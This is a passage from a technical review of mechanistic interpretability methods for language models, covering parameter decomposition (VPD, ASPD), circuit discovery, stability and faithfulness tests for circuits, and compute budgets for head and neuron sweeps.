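VPD has another penalty because a rank-one piece can combine two unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms read different directions but write along the same one, their sum, u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, is also rank-one. The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a piece matters, so it is larger for one piece that matters on 2% of inputs than for two pieces together that matter on 1% each.

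It isn't clear how strict the search should be. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which requiring complete resistance to the search would rule out a sensible decomposition, because the search exploits random interference among parts the model isn't using. They suggest requiring enough resistance to cover the removals people are likely to make, but they have no general way to set that level.

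### VPD on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text, then decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP weight matrices together. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and training used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 were active at each token position.

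The table below shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Pieces scaled at random between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
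| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 is large enough to match the model's loss at an early stage of its training. The loss is also lower when the supposedly unimportant pieces are kept at random strengths than when they are all removed, so together they still contribute to the model's performance.

Deliberately searching for a harmful combination does much more damage. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The trained decomposition is therefore far from meeting its defining condition, and combining explanations may not work as well as it should in theory.

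Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, replacing all four MLPs at once. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units, under all three ways of counting them. But they had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders on the output of each layer. When they matched the training objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, although it still held up better when tested on an objective other than the one it was trained on.

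A clearer advantage of VPD is that the number of active pieces depends little on how many the experimenter allows. Larger transcoders, by contrast, tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times as many pieces as in the main run, it used about the same number, with similar accuracy. This is some evidence that the pieces reflect structure in the model and not just the size of the decomposition.

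The researchers used an intruder test to compare how easy the units are to interpret. A language model receives several passages on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. VPD's pieces scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues used the same model to show how a small circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked twice for the pieces behind this prediction, once with the adversarial search and once with an ordinary mask.

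| Pieces kept | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at the worst strengths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two understandable paths. One carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and the other detects "lost" and promotes a pronoun. These paths are enough to produce "her", and they also work on "The lady lost". But the worst-case result shows that the remaining pieces can change the answer, so they matter too. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in most circuits found with ordinary masks.

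The circuit's true size may not be 150 pieces, because the search can set pieces to combinations that never occur when the model runs normally, and some of the 150 may be there only to counter those combinations. Both circuits are also more confident than the model, probably because the searches optimized for the correct word rather than for matching the model's own probabilities. The two counts are better treated as measuring different things, since six pieces can produce the word but about 150 are needed to protect it from most interference by the rest.

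### Attention behaviours that span heads

VPD can split attention in a way that gates on whole heads can't. Splitting the query and key matrices also splits each attention score into one term per pair of pieces, much as sparse features do. Leaving aside the adjustment for distance between tokens, the score in head h from position t to an earlier position s is

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_t)\,(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h)\,(v_{c'} \cdot x_s)$$

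where c runs over query pieces, c′ runs over key pieces, and uʰ is the part of a piece's output that belongs to head h. The second layer of the small model has 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, which makes 720 pairs to examine in each head.

One pair, a query piece and a key piece, accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens. The query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. The two interact most strongly at short distances, in several of the layer's six heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent positions, while removing most of the other query pieces changed average attention very little. Removing the pair's term from the attention scores also eliminated recent attention in every head where it had been moderate or large. This is good evidence that a single computation spans several heads, so an experimenter who found only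 the head with the strongest previous-token pattern would have found only part of it.

The same query piece also works with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair matters on 16% of tokens and directs attention to the most recent boundary in the text. Some heads attend a few tokens back for it, and others much further.

Some behaviours depend on fewer heads. Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and attends to an earlier "it" or "there". It acts mostly through one head and to a lesser extent through a second. Most query and key pieces have nonzero weights in every head, but that alone is weak evidence of a shared computation, because the weights in some heads may have no effect. The removal experiments are stronger evidence, but they cover only a few behaviours in one layer of a small model.

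### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece that becomes active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

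They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit, with fewer side effects near emoticons and in text generally. With only ten examples, LoRA did better near emoticons but disturbed other text more than the manual edit did. The researchers say they chose the task because the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons. So the experiment shows that a piece can be edited predictably in a favourable case, but ordinary training is better when there are enough examples.

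### The cost of predicting importance

The compute needed to train VPD depends heavily on the network that predicts importance. SPD used a tiny network for each piece, and its only input was that piece's input. VPD uses one large transformer that takes activations from every layer and position as input. In the paper's longer edition, Bushnaq and colleagues give this transformer eight layers and a width of 2,048, which imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Each training step also has to run the masked model several times to look for harmful combinations.

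The large predictor may cause another problem, since its choice of which pieces to switch on could itself help predict the next word. Bringing unselected pieces back at random and adversarial strengths limits this but doesn't rule it out, because the decomposition is weak against longer attacks.

Bushnaq and colleagues want better predictors and a better adversarial search before moving to larger models. They suggest decomposing a model only on the data relevant to one question, which might take less compute. They also point out that their method for building larger components groups only pieces active at the same position, so it would miss a mechanism whose parts act on different tokens. Their diagrams of connected pieces rely on gradients, which have the usual problem with saturated attention. The diagrams show which pieces influence which, but nobody could compute the model's answer from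 them.

### Attempts on larger models

Claims about scale need to distinguish decomposing one matrix of a large model from decomposing the whole model, which is a much larger task. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) used their method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), to decompose single matrices in models with billions of parameters, but the only whole model they decomposed was GPT-2 small.

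| Method | Model | What it split |
|---|---|---|
| SPD, 2025 | GPT-2 small | One layer |
| VPD, 2026 | Four-layer model, 67 million parameters | 24 matrices together |
| ASPD, September 2026 | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B | One matrix in each |
| ASPD, September 2026 | GPT-2 small | 72 matrices together |

Bushnaq and colleagues note in the VPD paper that the 2025 work on GPT-2 small didn't test its pieces against adversarial removal. Another method, Sparse Weight Decomposition (August 2026), looks for sparse representations of weights from which to extract circuits. Cao and colleagues consider its interpretability limited, but they left it out of their main comparison.

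ASPD avoids most of VPD's computation because it trains the active pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, so it doesn't need to measure effects at the end of the model. To determine which pieces are active, it learns sparse features of the residual stream. Each feature turns one piece fully on when the feature is active and off otherwise.

Cao and colleagues trained each method on 2 billion tokens of text, then ran an intruder test with five passages, where random guessing would score 0.20. They also tested a transcoder, treating it as a way to split the matrix.

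| Model and matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with a local loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On Gemma-2-2B, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD was no better than guessing. But Cao and colleagues ran VPD well beyond the scale at which its developers had shown it to work, and on a single matrix instead of a whole model. They also used the same loss weights for VPD in all three models. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised VPD's score on GPT-2 small to 0.53, close to the transcoder's, but only to 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically didn't solve the problem either. The comparison is therefore good evidence that VPD needs further development to work on larger models, but weaker evidence that it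 can't be made to work on them.

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD's training signal is too remote, since it comes from the model's final output. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output helped VPD only slightly, so the remote signal can't be the whole explanation. Linking pieces to features of the residual stream isn't always an advantage either, because the plain transcoder did about as well as ASPD on Qwen.

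ASPD also lacks the guarantees that motivated SPD and VPD. Its training doesn't test whether inactive pieces are harmless in other combinations, and it doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original matrix. When Cao and colleagues added random removals to the transcoder, its intruder score on GPT-2 small fell from 0.54 to 0.18. They still think testing combinations could be valuable, but leave adapting it to ASPD for later work.

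Without those guarantees, the main evidence that the pieces correspond to something in the weights comes from editing experiments. Cao and colleagues picked target features from a separate sparse autoencoder, subtracted the pieces that seemed to affect them most, and measured where the activations changed. When they edited Qwen-3-8B for one target at a time, 5.3% of the total change fell on the target with ASPD and 2.0% with VPD. ASPD's share was 6.7 times the share from removing random ASPD pieces, while VPD did no better than random removal. Even with ASPD, about 95% of the change fell on features that the edit wasn't meant to affect.

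The joint run on GPT-2 small took 250,000 training steps on four GPUs and produced 442,368 pieces. Cao and colleagues used them to revisit indirect object identification, with a prompt about Mary and John. One head in the model helps later heads avoid the repeated name. Removing a single query piece and a single key piece from that head's weights largely suppressed the relevant attention. But the pieces were not always specific enough. In an earlier head, the known circuit needs a signal meaning "the token after John", but ASPD found one for the token after any name. Training compared each matrix's output with the original separately, so small errors could add up when all 72 replacements run together.

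## Checking whether a result is stable, unique and better than chance

Every search described so far returns some set of components, even when the model has no separate mechanism for the behaviour, so the set needs testing. It makes sense to test first whether the set reproduces the behaviour, because stability and uniqueness matter little if it doesn't.

### Faithful, complete and small

Faithfulness measures how closely the model behaves as before when only the circuit C is left working. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measure it by the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions:

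$$D(C) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here p_M is the full model's prediction and p_C is the prediction with everything outside C ablated. Zero is perfect, but it is hard to say whether a value such as 0.4 is good. Many studies instead report the share of an effect that the circuit reproduces, as Marks and colleagues did for sparse features. For a prompt x₁, its corrupted version x₀ and a score m (such as the gap between two answers' logits), this is

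$$\Phi(C) = \frac{m_C(x_1) - m_M(x_0)}{m_M(x_1) - m_M(x_0)}$$

where everything outside C keeps the values it had on x₀. A circuit that reproduces the whole effect scores 1.

This ratio can mislead on single prompts. Suppose the full model's score rises by 5 on one prompt and the circuit's rises by 4, so Φ is 0.8. On another prompt the rises are 0.1 and 1.1, so Φ is 11, although the circuit is off by 1 in both cases. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces most extreme scores to this effect. One subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small scored about 20 away from the ideal value of 1, while most prompts from the same template did well. The worst scores tended to come from prompts on which the full model's score hardly changed. Dividing the circuit's average rise by the model's average rise prevents such extremes, but it gives exactly 1 in the example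 above because the two errors cancel. Averaging the absolute errors would avoid this cancellation.

A circuit is complete if it leaves out no other mechanism the model can use to do the task. The usual test is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. If accuracy stays above chance, the circuit is incomplete. Accuracy at chance is weaker evidence that the circuit is complete, because ablating it may also break early processing that another mechanism needs.

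Strictly speaking, a circuit is minimal if removing any part of it makes it perform worse. Most studies report only the share of edges kept, |C|/|E|, where E is the set of all edges. This measures the circuit's size but doesn't show whether each edge is needed.

### How the ablation changes the score

All of these scores depend on what replaces the ablated parts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) describes a 2024 survey by Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, which found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor choices in the researcher's method, and so reflected that method as well as the circuit.

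Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits for copying in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words and a target word, then ten unrelated words and the same five words again, and the model had to supply the target. When values from corrupted prompts replaced those of the edges left out of the circuit, every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. With average values, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%. With zeros, the circuits in the larger models did little better than chance.

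The choice of ablation also affects which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the "Alice and John" task with the same threshold and two kinds of replacement. Corrupted values gave circuits with an average of 353 edges and 90.8% accuracy, while zeros gave 2,195 edges and 87.5%. Each kind of replacement distorts the result differently, so neither score is the true one. Papers that report a faithfulness score should therefore name the ablation and ideally give a second score from another kind.

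Even with the same ablation method, a circuit can look better if the test restores more than the search selected. Suppose a circuit includes one of a head's 200 outgoing edges. An edge-level test lets only that edge carry its normal value, while a source-level test lets all 200 do so because the head belongs to the circuit. A claim about edges therefore needs the edge-level test. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that testing by source instead raised the accuracy of one set of edges by 85 percentage points.

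### Random sets of the same size

A faithful circuit should also beat random sets of equal size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. A circuit no better than its controls would rank first among the 101 sets about 1% of the time. The closure test for attention heads used only five random groups, so it supported a much weaker conclusion.

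A small random set of edges is easy to beat because it consists mostly of fragments, and information can reach the output only through an unbroken path. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not require their random sets to be connected, so beating them shows that the search found working paths, but not that it found better paths than a different search would. A more demanding test would use connected random sets with the same number of edges in each layer as the set the search found.

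Another option is to start with a partly working circuit and compare how much different edges improve it. In Pythia-1.4B, adding selected edges to such a circuit raised accuracy by 76 percentage points, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. This comparison is more informative because the random edges were also added to a circuit that partly worked.

### Measuring overlap

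If a search is reliable, running it again on similar data should give a similar circuit. The usual measure is the overlap already used to compare masks, known as the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of ten edges that share eight have 12 distinct edges in total, so their Jaccard index is 8/12, or 0.67. Two circuits of equal size need to share about 89% of their edges to reach an index of 0.8.

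The index also falls when circuits differ in size. A ten-edge circuit that lies inside a 100-edge circuit scores only 0.1, even though the two don't conflict. The overlap expected by chance grows with circuit size. Two random sets of k edges drawn from |E| have an expected index of roughly k/(2|E| − k), which is 0.003 for sets of 200 from GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without the circuit sizes and the value expected by chance.

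### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the stability of circuits found by edge attribution in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used three tasks, including "Alice and John", and changed the prompts in three ways. One was bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

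| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Surprisingly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than replacing it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual edges, but the averages may not be fully comparable. For instance, they did not paraphrase the subject–verb task.

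They trace some of the instability to the scores themselves. In GPT-2 small, the effect of patching a given edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When attribution estimates replaced real patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify an edge with ten times the effect of its neighbours, but not to rank edges that score 1.00 and 1.05. Edges near the cut-off therefore tend to move in and out of the circuit.

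The circuits also depended on the method's settings. On one task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one reasonable group of settings gave a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the median circuit. But many of the circuits compared were poor. Those for the "Alice and John" task had between 3 and 12 edges, and their outputs differed from the model's on 69 to 82% of prompts. The study is good evidence that a common procedure gives unstable results, but weaker evidence that faithful circuits are unstable.

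Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also point out that instability doesn't prove a model has several valid circuits, since some of it may be sampling noise. Stability doesn't prove that there is only one valid circuit either, because with enough prompts an attribution method will converge on a single ranking even in a model with two. For learned gates, an experimenter also has to vary the random seed, because doing so changed most of the roles that causal head gating assigned to attention heads.

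### CEAP and mixed templates

Wu and colleagues argue that part of the variation comes from the way EAP-IG averages gradients. As the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the original, EAP-IG gives each gradient along the way the same weight, even if a component's activation hardly moves during one step and jumps during the next. Their method, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

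$$I(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

where xᵏ is the input after k of K steps and aᵏ is the activation there.

The difference can change which components rank highest. Suppose two branches add their results to the output as an input x goes from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores in the limit of very small steps.

| Branch | Activation | Contribution to output | True effect | EAP-IG | CEAP |
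|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a = x | a² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | a = x³ | 1.5a² | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B, although patching B has the larger effect. Most of B's activation change happens late, where its gradient is steepest, and equal weights don't account for this. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks separate branches correctly when their contributions add up. The proof doesn't cover components that feed into each other.

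One test of stability compared the circuits found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000. It was run separately for each template in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were about as faithful. Better scoring therefore removes some of the variation, but a ranking that is right on average can still vary from sample to sample.

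Mixing prompt templates can also make a result unstable. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups by template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A circuit averaged over both groups would depend on how many prompts came from each template, so a search should treat templates separately before combining them.

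This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing. One possible reason is that Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which hides differences between individual prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since circuits that share few edges might still carry out the same computation.

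### Keeping only the parts that recur

The Certified Circuits method (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) leaves out unstable components. It works with any search that takes a dataset and returns a set of components.

1. Delete each example in the dataset with probability p, and run the search on the rest.
2. Repeat this with new random deletions, 1,000 times in the published tests.
3. Keep a component if the share of runs that select it is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.95. Rule it out if the share that reject it is above τ.
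4. Leave out the remaining components as undecided.

The method also guarantees some resistance to changes in the dataset. Suppose p is 0.6, τ is 0.95 and someone replaces one example. The random deletions remove the replacement in 60% of runs, and those runs give the same result as before. At most 40% can change, so a component that 95% of runs selected keeps at least 55%, which is still a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of runs delete both, and the majority is no longer safe. In general, the number of changes covered is

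$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Anani and colleagues say that the certified circuit can't change within this limit, but the calculation above supports a weaker guarantee. A component's share could fall from 95% to 55%. It would still have a majority, but it would miss the threshold if someone repeated the procedure on the changed dataset.

A guarantee against many changes requires a large dataset. With τ at 0.95, covering ten changes means deleting about 94% of the examples in every run. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the search's settings.

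Most of the tests used image models, but Anani and colleagues also applied the method to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. On the "Alice and John" task, the ordinary circuit needed 30.0% of the edges to reach 100% accuracy and the certified one needed 12.9%. On predicting a later year, the shares were 4.0% and 1.0%. They tuned p and τ for each task and reported the best result, so the reductions may be somewhat overstated. They used only image models to measure whether circuits stayed similar on new kinds of data.

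### Different circuits for one task

Chen and colleagues argue that a task usually has many valid circuits. They had already found two perfectly accurate circuits for the "Alice and John" task that shared only 96 edges. They repeated the search on eight other benchmark tasks in GPT-2 and found two circuits for each. These circuits were 91 to 100% accurate, and the two for each task overlapped by only 5 to 11%.

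Chen and colleagues also ran the search 20 times on the "Alice and John" task from different random starts. The circuits averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. When the search penalised reuse of edges from earlier runs, the number of shared edges fell to 11. They take this as evidence against a common core.

However, the 20 circuits had 11 edges in common, which chance is unlikely to explain. Each circuit used about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy with everything else set to zero. Removing just three of them from the circuits cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing between two names.

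Chen and colleagues reply that none of those three edges is essential on its own. Removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When they searched separately for each order of the names, they also found accurate circuits that contained none of the three. So the core may come from mixing templates, which fits Wu and colleagues' results.

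The completeness test also suggests that the two circuits are not simply independent routes that the model can use interchangeably. Everything outside the first circuit scored 46.2%, even though it included 93% of the second circuit, which scores 100% alone. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial to both circuits, or the other edges interfere when they are switched on.

### The case for one mechanism

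Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the copying task fixed and varied how common the words were, using four frequency ranges and a mixed control. They searched for a circuit on three fresh datasets for each of these five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same range had a mean overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different ranges. The difference between ranges is statistically reliable, but much smaller than the variation between repeated searches.

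The circuits nevertheless performed about equally well on each other's data, keeping 99 to 102% of their accuracy when run on another dataset from the same frequency range. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between a small universal core and the full circuit. Only 1 to 2% of the edges found in a single condition reappeared in all three searches for that condition. This is good evidence that much of the structural difference is noise from the search.

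Less convincingly, Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that adding "band-specific" edges to the core helped almost equally on all frequency ranges. The gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuits, but elsewhere they say that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that several conditions share, which should help on all ranges.

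Good performance on other words also can't show that two circuits work the same way, because two different copying mechanisms would both work on rare and common words. The individual heads provide better evidence. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attend from the final position to the word being copied were in the part common to every condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The tests then found differences in both structure and function.

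### Varying every reasonable choice

To test whether circuits are reliable enough for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, Mahale varied the search method, ablation, corrupted prompts, measure, threshold, wording and random seed on the "Alice and John" task in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

Much of that disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The sample includes 2,492 circuits with 10 edges and 2,067 with 10,000. The Jaccard index between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit can't exceed 0.001, even when the larger contains the smaller. Such pairs make up 18% of the total.

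Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs of circuits. Among pairs of equal size, 27.5% still differed about where the behaviour was, compared with 42.3% for random circuits of matched sizes. Discovered circuits were therefore more stable than chance. This advantage came from circuits of up to 200 edges, because larger random circuits touched nearly every component and so almost always produced the same statement.

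To test whether these circuits shared a mechanism, Mahale compared which prompts they answered correctly. Raw agreement can be high by accident. Two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of prompts even if their errors are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015.

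Mahale takes this as evidence against a shared mechanism. It does show a weakness in the work by Bayat Makou and colleagues. They cite agreement of 78 to 93% between circuits in the four larger models, but with the accuracies they report, the circuits would agree about 79 to 92% of the time even if their errors were unrelated.

But a kappa near zero doesn't show that the mechanisms differ either. Two incomplete copies of one mechanism could fail on different prompts because they lack different edges. Many of Mahale's circuits also couldn't do the task. At one end of the size range, their accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing. The grid included different prompt samples and wordings, and the paper doesn't explain how it matched prompts across these variations. Comparing answers to different prompts would push kappa towards zero.

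### What would settle the dispute

Determining whether a model performs a task through one mechanism or several requires comparing circuits that are faithful, similar in size and tested on the same prompts. Even then, overlap and accuracy are not enough to settle the question. If two circuits are separate mechanisms, each should still do most of the task after the edges they share are removed, with everything outside that circuit switched off. If both fail, their small overlap contains something essential to the task.

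An experimenter could also test whether the circuits use a shared head in the same way. Suppose both include a head that marks the repeated name. The experimenter could record the head's output in the first circuit and substitute it for the head's output in the second, using a prompt with a different repeated name. If the second circuit then avoids the newly marked name, the head plays the same role in both. If the substitution breaks the circuit or has no effect, the two circuits probably use the head differently.

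An even more direct test would use prompts on which the proposed mechanisms give different answers. The three-edge path in GPT-2 small may choose a name by counting, whereas the intact model attends to particular names. In "When Alice and John went to the store, Alice was thirsty, so John gave a drink to", each name appears twice, so counting cannot favor either. If the full model still chooses Alice and the three-edge circuit does not, the two work differently.

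### Models with a known answer

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which of several circuits is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose circuits they already know. The tiny compiled transformers used to test ACDC and Edge Pruning are one example, and InterpBench is a larger collection of such models. EAP-IG did only slightly better than plain EAP on InterpBench, where the circuits are also very small.

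According to Chen and colleagues, the circuit track of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) favours circuits that perform well with few components. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the version of EAP-IG that interpolates between inputs had the best average score on MIB, though other attribution methods were competitive. Their own comparison on the copying task gave very different results.

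| Pythia model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy, same size | EAP-IG accuracy, larger circuit | Size of larger circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42% | 24% | 36% | 1.5 times ACDC's |
| 160M | 92% | 15% | 49% | 2 times |
| 410M | 96% | 9% | 58% | 3 times |
| 1B | 93% | 6% | 58% | 3 times |
| 1.4B | 88% | 2% | 60% | 5 times |

Each of the larger circuits is the smallest one that kept at least half of the model's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that EAP-IG, unlike ACDC, scores edges independently, so the top edges may not form connected paths. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the edges were selected rather than from their scores. Wu and colleagues, for example, use a selection rule that drops edges with nothing before or after them. Edge Pruning did best in the earlier comparison on the "Alice and John" task, so no method has done best on every test.

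Chen and colleagues object that these benchmarks assume a single correct circuit. Comparing a result with one known circuit counts every edge of a valid alternative as a mistake, which is reasonable only if the builders have made sure that the model uses no other circuit. Rewarding small circuits also rewards possible shortcuts, such as the three-edge path in GPT-2 small.

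## What each method costs as models grow, and how to choose one

Almost every search, and every check on its result, involves running the model again, so the available compute often limits which methods an experimenter can use. More hardware solves only some of the problems that come with larger models, and estimating the compute needed for one model helps to identify which ones.

### A budget for Llama-3.1-8B

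Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 prompts of 256 tokens each. A forward pass takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters. One GPU might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second, which is around 40% of the peak 16-bit rate of an Nvidia H100. Running the intact model on all the prompts then takes

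$$\frac{2 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 256{,}000}{4\times10^{14}} \approx 10.2 \text{ seconds}$$

The table below counts cost in forward-equivalents. One forward-equivalent is the computation of one forward pass on one prompt, so this run costs 1,000.

| Search | Forward-equivalents | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution, zero baseline | 3,000 | 31 seconds |
| Attribution averaged over ten points | 30,000 | 5 minutes |
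| Head gating, one seed | 18,000 | 3 minutes |
| Head gating, ten seeds | 180,000 | 31 minutes |
| Ablating each of 1,024 heads | 1.02 million | 2.9 hours |
| Ablating each of 458,752 neurons | 459 million | 54 days |
| Ablating each of 523,776 pairs of heads | 524 million | 62 days |
| Ablating every set of three heads | 178 billion | 58 years |

These figures assume that the text is fixed in advance, so the model reads each prompt in one pass and generates nothing. They count a backward pass as two forward passes, which is too many if the program skips the gradients of the frozen weights. They also assume that every ablation reruns the whole model, although restarting at the affected layer would take less computation. They leave out the time needed to load the model and the computation for comparing tokens in attention, which adds less than half a percent at this length.

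The neuron sweep would take 54 days on one GPU, or about 1,300 GPU-hours, which is not far above the 1,120 that Bhaskar and colleagues used to fit masks to CodeLlama-13B. Because each ablation is independent, 54 GPUs could finish the sweep in a day. Attribution is still the sensible first step because it takes about 150,000 times less compute, and a sweep can then check the components it ranks highest.

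The running time of a head sweep also grows faster with model size than that of attribution. Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters and five times as many heads (5,120). A head sweep would take about 44 times as long, or 5.3 days of GPU time, because there are more heads to remove and each run takes longer. Attribution would take about nine times as long, or four and a half minutes. Gating would also take about nine times as long, provided that the larger model doesn't need more training steps.

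### Whether head gating takes minutes

Nam and colleagues say that fitting the gates takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. The gating rows in the table use the step counts from the example on PyPI. One seed takes 1,500 updates if the 500 without a penalty are followed by 500 for the fit that rewards opening gates and another 500 for the fit that rewards closing them. Each update combines the gradients from four batches, so one seed needs 6,000 batches. With one prompt per batch and three forward-equivalents per prompt, the total is 18,000 forward-equivalents per seed.

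The time grows in proportion to the batch size, which the listing doesn't give. With eight prompts per batch, one seed takes 25 minutes and ten take about four hours. These are the package's settings and may not match the original study's, since none of the paper's authors owns the package's repository.

Prompt length matters as much. The package's loader for mathematics puts 50 worked examples in each prompt. If each example is 200 tokens, the prompt is 10,000 tokens long, and one seed would take at least two hours even with one prompt per batch. The claim that fitting takes minutes is therefore credible for a single fit on short prompts, and Ren and colleagues support it by reporting fits of 39 to 88 seconds. But head roles change so much between seeds that one fit isn't enough, so a usable result is more likely to take hours.

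### Measured times

Real experiments can take far more compute than planned. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compares a full sweep with a gradient-based method that needs fewer interventions. The sweep alters each head's attention for ten relations between tokens, one at a time, and measures the effect on ContraPro, a translation test set.

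| Model | Full sweep | With gradients | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 537 GPU-hours | 21 GPU-hours | 26 times |
| EuroLLM 9B | 5,824 GPU-hours | 175 GPU-hours | 33 times |

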